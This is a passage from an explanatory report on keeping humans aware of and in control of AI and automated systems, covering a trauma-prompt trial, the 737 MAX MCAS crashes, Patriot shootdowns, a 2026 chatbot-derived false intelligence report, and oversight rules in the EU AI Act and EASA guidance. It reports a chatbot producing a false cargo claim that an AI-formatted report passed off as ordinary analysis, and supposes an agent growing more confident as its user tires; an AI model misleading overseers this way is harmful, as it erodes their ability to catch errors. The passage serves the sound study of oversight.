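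Another objection is that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations help only attentive readers and that no interface can fully make up for hours of giving approvals. This is their most convincing reply. In the experiments where explanations improved decisions, people were reading them, and a developer who has stopped reading will not benefit from better ones.

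The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour. Better alignment would still make supervision less critical. For example, an adviser that misses 1 hazard in 100 leaves less for the transporter to catch than one that misses 10 in 100. But someone has to verify that the agent is that reliable, and approvals from people who didn't check its output are not evidence that it is.

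## What has happened in hospitals, aircraft and military operations?

Some of the best evidence that context-driven support helps in real work comes from medicine. The most thoroughly investigated failures were in aviation and air defence.

### Prompts for trauma teams

When a badly injured patient reaches hospital, the trauma team has to secure the airway, stop the bleeding and find hidden injuries, working largely from memory. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management*, a systematic review, cites only 53% compliance with treatment protocols, even in established trauma centres with experienced staff.

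The Alfred Hospital in Melbourne built a system to prompt its trauma teams during initial treatment. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), a summary from a US health agency, the system reads heart rate, blood pressure and other signs from the monitors. A nurse types in what the monitors can't detect, such as how conscious the patient is. More than 40 algorithms turn these data into prompts, which a large overhead screen lists in order of urgency. One prompt might remind the team to roll the patient over and examine the back. If blood pressure is low, another might remind them to control external bleeding, transfuse blood and check for air trapped in the chest. The team can ignore a prompt, but the system then requests a reason, which makes it harder to skip a step by accident.

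This is a modest form of context-driven support. The prompts depend on the patient's condition, but the system has no model of what each team member knows. Because everybody in the room sees the same screen, the system avoids the mismatches that tailored messages can cause.

Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011), in *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*, tested the system on severely injured adults in a randomised trial from January 2006 to February 2008. Staff had the prompts in two of the hospital's trauma bays and gave usual care in two others. The researchers also assessed an earlier baseline group. They used video to check the first 30 minutes of each patient's treatment and counted departures from the treatment algorithms as errors. A critical decision came up every 72 seconds, or about 25 times per patient.

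| Group | Patients | Errors per patient | Errors in managing shock, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before the trial | 300 | 2.53 | 0.75 |
| Usual care during the trial | 436 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| Prompts during the trial | 435 | 2.13 | 0.55 |

Among patients treated during the trial, those treated with prompts had 0.17 fewer errors each than those treated without them (p = 0.04), a reduction of about 7%, or one error for every six patients. This comparison is fairer than one with the baseline group, which gives a reduction more than twice as large, because over half of that reduction also occurred in the bays without prompts. Almost all of the fall in errors in managing shock occurred without the system's help. The share of patients treated without any error rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but AHRQ PSNet's account shows that the 16.0% comes from the baseline group, so the increase probably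 overstates the system's effect.

Some patient outcomes also improved. Aspiration pneumonia, which people get when food or fluid enters the lungs, affected 2.5% of patients treated with prompts (about 11) and 5.3% of those who had usual care (about 23; p = 0.046). Patients treated with prompts also needed less blood, which AHRQ PSNet links to better use of pressure dressings. These results matter more than the error count, because a system that reminds people to follow algorithms should reduce departures from them whether or not patients benefit.

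The trial had weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. Staff knew whether they had the prompts, which may have made them more careful in those bays. But if the same people also worked in the other bays, they may have applied what they had learned from the prompts, which would make the system look less useful than it was. The main outcome was errors, and the trial was too small to measure the effect on survival precisely. If 10% of patients died with usual care, for example, a trial of this size could reliably detect a benefit only if the prompts cut deaths by about half.

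In November 2008 the hospital made the system mandatory for all major trauma patients. By 2018 its staff had used it in 35,000 resuscitations, and trauma centres in China, India and Saudi Arabia have also installed it. This record shows that busy teams can work with such prompts for years, but it adds little to the evidence that patients benefit, because the hospital no longer had a comparison group treated without prompts.

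Later studies have been smaller. A German team developed TraumaFlow, which guides staff through the treatment of patients with several severe injuries. Vogel, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *In vitro evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support system*, tested it outside real care. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, then used it in 30 real cases, alongside the standard paper protocol. Thirty cases can be enough to learn whether staff find a system workable, but they are too few to learn whether it prevents complications, since at the Alfred's usual-care rate only one or two of 30 patients would get aspiration pneumonia.

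### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong prompt in a trauma bay does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the aircraft's controls itself.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation. It followed a fixed rule, did not learn and had no model of the crew. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

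On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, had pushed the nose down in response to a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that was out by about 21 degrees, according to its 2019 final report. The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up, but each correction reset the software, so it could activate again a few seconds later on the same false reading. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

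The crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals and pilot training. The Indonesian investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The investigators also found that this crew had left the step out of the maintenance log. In Endsley's terms, the airline had poor team SA, because neither the engineers nor the next crew learned what had worked.

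Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor. The crew switched it off after a sensor failed, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air stopped them from turning the wheel that adjusts the tail by hand. Later the motor came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but said the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft.

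Ignorance of MCAS alone does not easily explain both crashes. The Lion Air crew had no mental model of the system, but the Ethiopian crew had at least an outline of one, which they had to apply within minutes of take-off, at low altitude and with several alarms going off.

Boeing misjudged the danger partly because it tested pilots' responses without those alarms. According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted push from MCAS. It checked this by making the tail move in a simulator, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. That failure would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, while the airline pilots faced several that seemed to have different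 causes. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that even one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

MCAS did what its designers intended it to do when an aircraft's nose was too high, even though the nose was not too high. It also met all the conditions that Woods and Sarter had linked 20 years earlier to automation surprises. It acted without an instruction, crews had gaps in their mental models of it, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active.

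Boeing had to change the MCAS software before the MAX could carry passengers again. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome the push by pulling back on the control column. The first change makes a misreading less likely, and the other two limit the damage if one happens. A context-driven system needs both kinds of protection at least as much, because it uses more data and makes more inferences from them. For example, if an adviser in the collapsed building could lock doors, it should not be able to lock the east corridor repeatedly based on images from one dusty camera.

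### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

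According to the UK Ministry of Defence's published summary of the Tornado investigation, a classification error combined with several other problems to cause the shootdown. The Patriot system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered the many such missiles in use around the world, although much narrower criteria would have suited the threat from Iraq. The aircraft should have identified itself by replying to a coded radio signal but did not, probably because its equipment was faulty.

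The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic that other units had. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about the particular threats in Iraq or how to spot false alarms. They believed a missile was coming towards them and fired in self-defence.

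Human approval offered little protection because most of the crew's evidence came from the machine that had made the mistake. To catch the error, the crew needed an independent source, such as a record of the Tornado's route home.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to deal with. Relying on the software this much would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up.

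With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier would be wrong in many of its warnings. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). It would give about four false warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. Operators who had learned to trust Patriot for heavy missile attacks were therefore relying on it too much when missiles were few, although the software was the same.

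The wider military context should have changed how the crews interpreted each warning. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also criticised the poor performance of the identification signals and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. The Tornado crew's experience showed that more control would help little without that shared picture.

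### The false report about a Chinese ship

A chatbot contributed to a similar mistake in the US military during the 2026 war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

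*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They discovered that the report was partly the work of a chatbot, and the military called off the operation.

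People did check the chatbot's answer, but very late. The analyst had the first opportunity to check it but passed the claim on. Everyone who received the report afterwards saw it in the usual format, which apparently made it look like an analyst's ordinary work. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it added no evidence about the cargo but removed the signs that might have prompted a reader to ask where the claim came from.

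The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas CNN's sources attributed it to the chatbot. Both can be true, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's answer, but they point to different remedies. A link from each claim to its source might have exposed the error if the chatbot invented a connection that was in none of its sources. It would have helped less if the chatbot drew a plausible but wrong conclusion from a vague manifest, because the analyst would have needed to know about the cargo to catch the mistake.

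The public evidence does not show which of these happened. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. Only one of the four gave the most alarming descriptions, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

The chatbot was also a simpler tool than the adviser in the collapsed building. It answered one analyst's question, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it tracked a team or decided when to interrupt. But it did combine several sources into a judgement about a situation, and other people build on that part of a context-driven system's work. A transporter who reads "the east stairs are clear" on a tidy map is in much the same position as the officers who read the report.

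Three Democratic senators soon asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate the episode, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In their letter, they also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

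The role of AI in the Minab strike, which hit a school, is even less clear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error for more than 150 deaths. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one target as a school. It also cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. People are responsible for keeping target data up to date, but a system that presents thousands of targets can make an outdated entry harder to notice. Until investigators publish what each person saw, it is too early to call the strike a failure of AI or to rule out AI as a cause.

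### Pilots and drone wingmen

The US Air Force expects future pilots to direct armed drones that fly alongside their own aircraft. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the service's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors and aircraft are connected. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032 and expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade. The Air Force has not made clear how many drones each pilot will direct, but past proposals ranged from three to eight.

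Cropsey was judging future operations and cited no incident or experiment with the drones. The concern is still reasonable, because participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study who had no aid missed most changes on a map while supervising only two simulated vehicles, even though they didn't also have to fly an aircraft.

He proposed making the pilot's decisions simple, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is easy to use although its electronics are extremely complex. This would reduce the load, but a pilot deciding whether to fire may need to know how the system reached its result, which a phone's owner rarely does. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship also had a simple decision, because the report had left out the doubtful part. A better display for drone pilots would keep the few facts that could change the decision, such as which sensor identified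 the target and whether a second sensor confirmed it.

Cropsey also wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in virtual training before it risks lives. Boeing's simulator tests are a warning that the virtual missions will have to include failed sensors and all the problems that accompany them, such as false tracks, contradictory alarms and lost radio links.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

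A single accident can refute an assumption, as Lion Air 610 did by showing that trained crews do not always recognise and counter MCAS quickly. Investigations can also uncover causes that an experimenter would not have thought to include, such as communications equipment still being in transit when the Patriot crew fired.

Estimating how often a system fails requires knowing how often people use it. Aviation authorities can make such estimates because they count flights. According to the House committee, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated after the first MAX crash that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The estimate for Patriot, two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties or one in 20,500, is rougher because some of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

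Even a rough estimate of the error rate with the chatbot would require a count of the intelligence reports that analysts have written with AI. One mistake this serious would be alarming in 500 reports, but in 500,000 it might mean that analysts make fewer serious mistakes with AI than alone. To compare the two, one would also need the error rate of analysts working alone. The reports would be hard to count because, as CNN found, different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures.

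The cases that become public are also an unusual selection. The public learned about the Chinese ship because people talked to journalists. An analyst who notices a chatbot's mistake within a minute and deletes it usually has nothing to report. A false claim that nobody acts on may also go unnoticed. The public cases could therefore make AI look more or less dangerous than it is.

Successes are even harder to count, because a success is often something that did not happen. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits an AI tool with saving aircraft during the campaign against Iran. He may be right, and a commander is well placed to notice when a tool is useful. But checking the claim would require estimating how many of those aircraft would have been lost without the tool, and finding out whether it put any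 others in danger.

Hindsight also distorts our view of these events, and it is the basis of Dekker's objection to "loss of situation awareness". Flight recorders and radar data limit this problem by preserving some of what people saw at the time, but even a careful account based on four anonymous sources preserves much less.

Researchers at the Alfred Hospital could measure a difference of 0.17 errors per patient because they reviewed video of ordinary cases treated with and without the prompts, including those in which nothing went wrong.

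## What can designers, employers and regulators do to keep people aware?

The Alfred Hospital ran a randomised trial of its trauma prompts before making them mandatory. Most other measures for keeping people aware of what an AI system is doing have had much weaker tests, or none. Some take little enough effort to adopt anyway, but others take time from people who are already busy.

### Showing what the system has inferred

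A context-driven adviser can give bad advice because it has wrongly inferred what someone is doing, as when it interpreted the engineer's retreat as a walk towards the medic and sent the medic a message to stay. Designers can address this by showing people what the system has inferred and letting them correct it. The engineer's screen could show "Going to the medic?", and tapping "No" would correct the map and withdraw the message to the medic.

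The adviser should put the question to the engineer because he knows where he is going, while the medic can only guess. Answering takes him a few seconds, so the adviser should ask only when the answer would change what it sends. Corrections can also be wrong. If the medic marks the north passage as clear because she hasn't heard about the rubble, the adviser should store this as her report, with the time, and keep the transporter's report beside it.

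The evidence for this measure is indirect. In the Mars landing experiments, seeing the facts helped people resist wrong advice, but they had no way to correct the computer. The National Academies committee says two-way communication about such assessments still needs research.

The committee also recommends displays that show team members what a teammate is looking at and what it means for that teammate's role. The transporter could then check whether the medic had received the warning about the corridor, which he can't tell from his own messages. Few people want to see everyone else's information all the time, so the committee suggests filters that users can switch on and off.

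### Announcing changes of mode

If the adviser stops checking the drones' video and the transporter doesn't notice, nobody is checking it. A permanent label on his screen, such as "You are checking the video", would help more than a single message, which he might read while carrying a stretcher and then forget.

Laboratory research gives some support for this. In experiments reviewed by Hinss and colleagues, tired people found it easier to switch tasks when a cue signalled when to switch than when they had to remember. However, the tasks involved simple rules, and nobody was taking over from automation.

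A safer design would keep the adviser checking until the transporter accepts the task. In the earlier example, the crew missed about 12 of 100 hazards, 10 of them because neither the transporter nor the adviser was checking. If the adviser had continued, it would have caught nine of those 10, leaving about three missed in total. The transporter would have to make an extra tap at each handover, and the method fails if he gets used to tapping without reading.

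Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, makes several proposals for future experiments. Pilots should be able to see at a glance whether a system is only advising, needs their consent to act or may act alone in an emergency. Changes between these modes should be predictable and, where possible, reversible. Midwood also predicts that increasing support in steps will work better than an abrupt transfer of control, unless there is no time for steps.

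### Sending fewer messages without hiding information

People who receive too many warnings stop responding to them, a problem called alert fatigue. According to Hinss and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly found it in health care, and also in mining and construction. Designers can limit how many messages a system sends, but the limit should apply only to routine messages, because a cap on all of them could block the most important one. If the adviser may send only four texts in ten minutes and has used them all on routine updates, it can't warn the medic about the beam.

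Filtering can also hide warnings that people need. In the earlier example, the adviser withheld six warnings from the medic, and she needed three of them. The adviser could instead mark all six places on her map without sending a text. If she then checked her route before leaving the patient, she would find the three dangers she didn't know about.

This takes none of her time while she is treating somebody and a few seconds when she is ready to move. But it works only if she looks at the map, and busy people may not. A designer would have to watch crews at work to find out how often they open it. If they rarely do, the adviser needs to send more of the doubtful warnings.

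### Helping people catch up

The transporter loses track of the search whenever he takes a casualty out to the ambulances, so he needs to know what has changed when he returns. The National Academies committee expects the same problem in military teams whose members join and leave at different times, and says they need frequent, efficient updates.

A video replay or a written list of events could help people resume a monitoring task after an interruption. St. John and colleagues found in 2005 that the list helped more and that the replay was typically slower. Scott, Mercier and colleagues tried to combine the two in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006).

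Nine university students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, changing the drones' routes when new threats or targets appeared. Six times, they had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. The researchers compared three versions of the workstation. One had a timeline with an icon for each event, and clicking an icon showed the workstation's map as it had been at that moment. Another had the same timeline and also replayed any chosen period at about ten times normal speed. The third had neither aid. All three had a message log that showed critical events in red.

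Students with either aid reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. The 90% figure may overstate how much they had taken in, because they used some of the icons only to fill in the report. The aids made no significant difference to how quickly students recovered from an interruption (p = 0.63). Students with an aid tended to recover faster when the situation was complex, especially if they could only click on icons, and slower after simple changes.

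The effect on decisions was even less certain. The paper calls the improvement in simple decisions significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is above even the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. Complex decisions did not improve (p = 0.82), although they depended most on past events. For example, a student had to know that a threat was moving south to see that a drone should go around its north side. With about three students per version, one unusually good or bad student could have changed the results.

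The students' comments are more useful to a designer. Several found the timeline cluttered. Before changing a route, they relied on the icons for threats and targets and ignored those for routine changes in a drone's status. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that affect the mission's goals, and making clear how past events relate to the current situation.

*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) later described the replay tool as beneficial, a stronger claim than the first experiment justifies. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) provides better support. In its experiment, participants acting as the commander of a simulated drone team recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with an event timeline.

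For the transporter, a good catch-up aid might be two lines: "East corridor closed. Two casualties waiting at the west entrance." He could read this in a few seconds and open the full timeline if something didn't make sense.

### Practice, rotation and planned failures

Employers can address problems that a display can't, such as fading skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. A developer who programs without an agent for half a day each week loses its help for about a tenth of the working week. A rescue crew should practise without AI in exercises, since switching off a useful adviser during a real search could lead to deaths. Mitchell and colleagues don't say how much practice is enough, and the answer probably differs between jobs.

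Breaks and rotation address fatigue. In studies reviewed by Hinss and colleagues, attention worsened after 20 minutes of driving and after 35 to 150 minutes of various laboratory tasks. But each rotation brings in someone who has to learn the current situation. If that takes three minutes, it takes up 15% of the time when people rotate every 20 minutes and 5% when they rotate every hour. In a process plant, where operators may need much longer to get a feel for the process, rotating every 20 minutes would make little sense.

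Training can also help people understand how the system fails. A specific warning, such as the one about dust and the adviser's map, is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because it tells the crew when to check. Midwood recommends that pilots practise with false alarms, missed detections, lost sensors and conflicting advice. Researchers could test such training with the Mars task by telling half the participants beforehand which weather makes the computer fail, then checking whether they reject more of its wrong advice than the other half. The training has to be updated when the software changes.

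As a harder test, an instructor could deliberately make the AI fail during an exercise, for example by feeding it old video, and see whether the crew notices that the map is out of date. The exercise should include the other problems that would accompany such a failure, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests during ordinary work, using planted mistakes that they call canaries. If a reviewer misses one, the employer can give them a break, a different task or more training. Airports already do something similar by showing X-ray screeners images of weapons that are not in the bags.

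Planted mistakes are useful because real ones may be too rare to show how well a reviewer catches them. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 pieces of work and a reviewer checks 50 pieces a day. The reviewer will encounter a real mistake about once in ten working days, so planting one every day would give ten times as much evidence. Even so, a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted mistakes could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. Planting mistakes more often would narrow that range sooner, but it would take more of the reviewer's time and might make them more alert than usual. The employer also has to remove any planted mistakes the reviewer misses before anybody uses the work.

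### Remedies for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. The table gives an example of each, with its most obvious cost.

| Group | Example | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Slower work, and users may dislike it |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only before consequential actions | Someone has to list those actions in advance |
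| Behavioural monitoring | Software notices when reviews get shorter but approvals don't fall | Surveillance of employees |
| Training and exercises | People regularly work without AI | Less output in the meantime |
| Workload and scheduling | Several people share a long watch | More staff and more handovers |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't profit from approving the work | The employer needs an independent expert |

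Designers could save the most time by choosing which actions a person reviews and how those actions are grouped. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's work would take five hours. If only 12 of those actions need approval, the checks take six minutes, but nobody will stop a dangerous action that the designer didn't mark for approval. Agents can also present related changes together, which makes them easier to judge. This is best for changes that are easy to reverse, because the reviewer sees the first change only after the agent has made the last.

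Monitoring data is harder to interpret. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays steady, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention or become more skilled, or the agent may have improved. An employer could plant mistakes to tell these explanations apart. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers might use the data to judge employees, and that people may adapt to whatever the software measures. A reviewer who knows that short reviews raise suspicion can, for example, leave the window open longer.

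They also mention "guardian agents", AI systems that would watch for signs of poor oversight and alert or help the user. These agents would also be context-driven support, so they would have to infer inattention from behaviour and could make the same kinds of mistakes as the rescue adviser.

The paper tests none of these remedies. Most come from earlier research on automation, decision aids and workplace fatigue. Others are new proposals, such as checking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, or whether an agent's writing becomes more confident as its user tires. Asking people to decide before they see advice is meant to stop the advice from anchoring their judgement. Participants in the Mars experiments did this in every condition, so the experiments can't show whether it helps. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that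 reduce overreliance, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave such measures out.

They recommend combining several remedies, and point out that breaks, rotation, planted mistakes and audits still work when a reviewer's judgement is getting worse, which is a good reason to start with those. A prompt such as "What evidence would change your mind?" helps only if a tired reviewer makes the effort to answer it.

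### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The developer can identify some oversight measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

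The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that the EU AI Act covers the ability to intervene and to override or disregard the output. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* cites a separate article that requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

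None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the new start date is 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

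The Act will also leave out many of the systems described so far. It exempts AI used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't have covered Patriot. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk. The rescue adviser might be high-risk if it decided which casualty should leave first, because the Act's high-risk list includes emergency triage.

### How European aviation guidance treats human-AI teams

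Aviation has more detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper classifies systems by what the AI does and how much authority the user keeps.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
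| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | None |

The rescue adviser's map updates are level 1A, and its exit recommendations are level 1B. An assistant that sets up an aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land is at 2A. A virtual co-pilot that shares goals with the pilot and can renegotiate who does what is at 2B. A system is classified by its highest capability, and its classification doesn't change during a flight. An adaptive system that usually gives advice but sometimes takes over decisions must therefore always meet the stricter requirements.

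Shared situation awareness becomes a requirement at level 2B. EASA says the system should build a "situation representation", a term it chose to avoid attributing awareness to a machine. The system should give users information that suits their current task and the phase of the operation. The developer must ensure that the shared picture reflects the user's own, and the system must be able to change its picture when the user asks.

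This would let a pilot correct a wrong inference, but it could also hide a useful disagreement, because if the pilot is mistaken and the system adopts the pilot's view, both will be wrong. EASA partly guards against this by asking that the system propose a better solution, with reasons, when the user's strategy is poor. The user can then reject it. A display that kept both views and marked the difference would be safer still.

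The guidance also says when the system should inform the crew. For example, it should tell them before it lowers the landing gear, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. Explanations should be short when time is critical, and users should be able to ask for more detail. This fits the evidence on transparency. But the objective on shared situation awareness doesn't set a score for teams to reach, so a developer could add the required features without showing that pilots know more.

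The concept paper is guidance, not yet law. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds level 3 and took comments until 12 August. Separately, EASA has drafted detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would apply these to the different parts of aviation.

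### Can people do what the rules ask?

Critics object that such rules assume abilities people don't have. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that people trust accurate systems more, which makes them less likely to notice when those systems fail. A better system may therefore be harder to supervise, a problem the essay says Article 14 doesn't seriously address. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can.

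Speed makes the problem worse. The National Academies committee describes people who supervise very fast operations as "on the loop" and doesn't expect them to step in before an error happens, though they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. Stepping in afterwards is enough for an error like a badly sorted file, but not for a missile launch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act arguably places the first duty on developers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says they should provide instructions and mechanisms that help the overseer decide when to intervene. If a system's safety depends on someone checking 600 actions an hour, and nobody can, then people can't "effectively" oversee it. Its developer would have to slow it down, restrict what it can do alone or add automatic limits, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS.

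How well this works will depend on what regulators accept as proof. Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it, but a company might still claim that a warning on the login screen keeps overseers aware of it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A regulator could test this by having trained users work with the system at full speed, making it fail without warning, and counting how many failures they catch in time to prevent harm.
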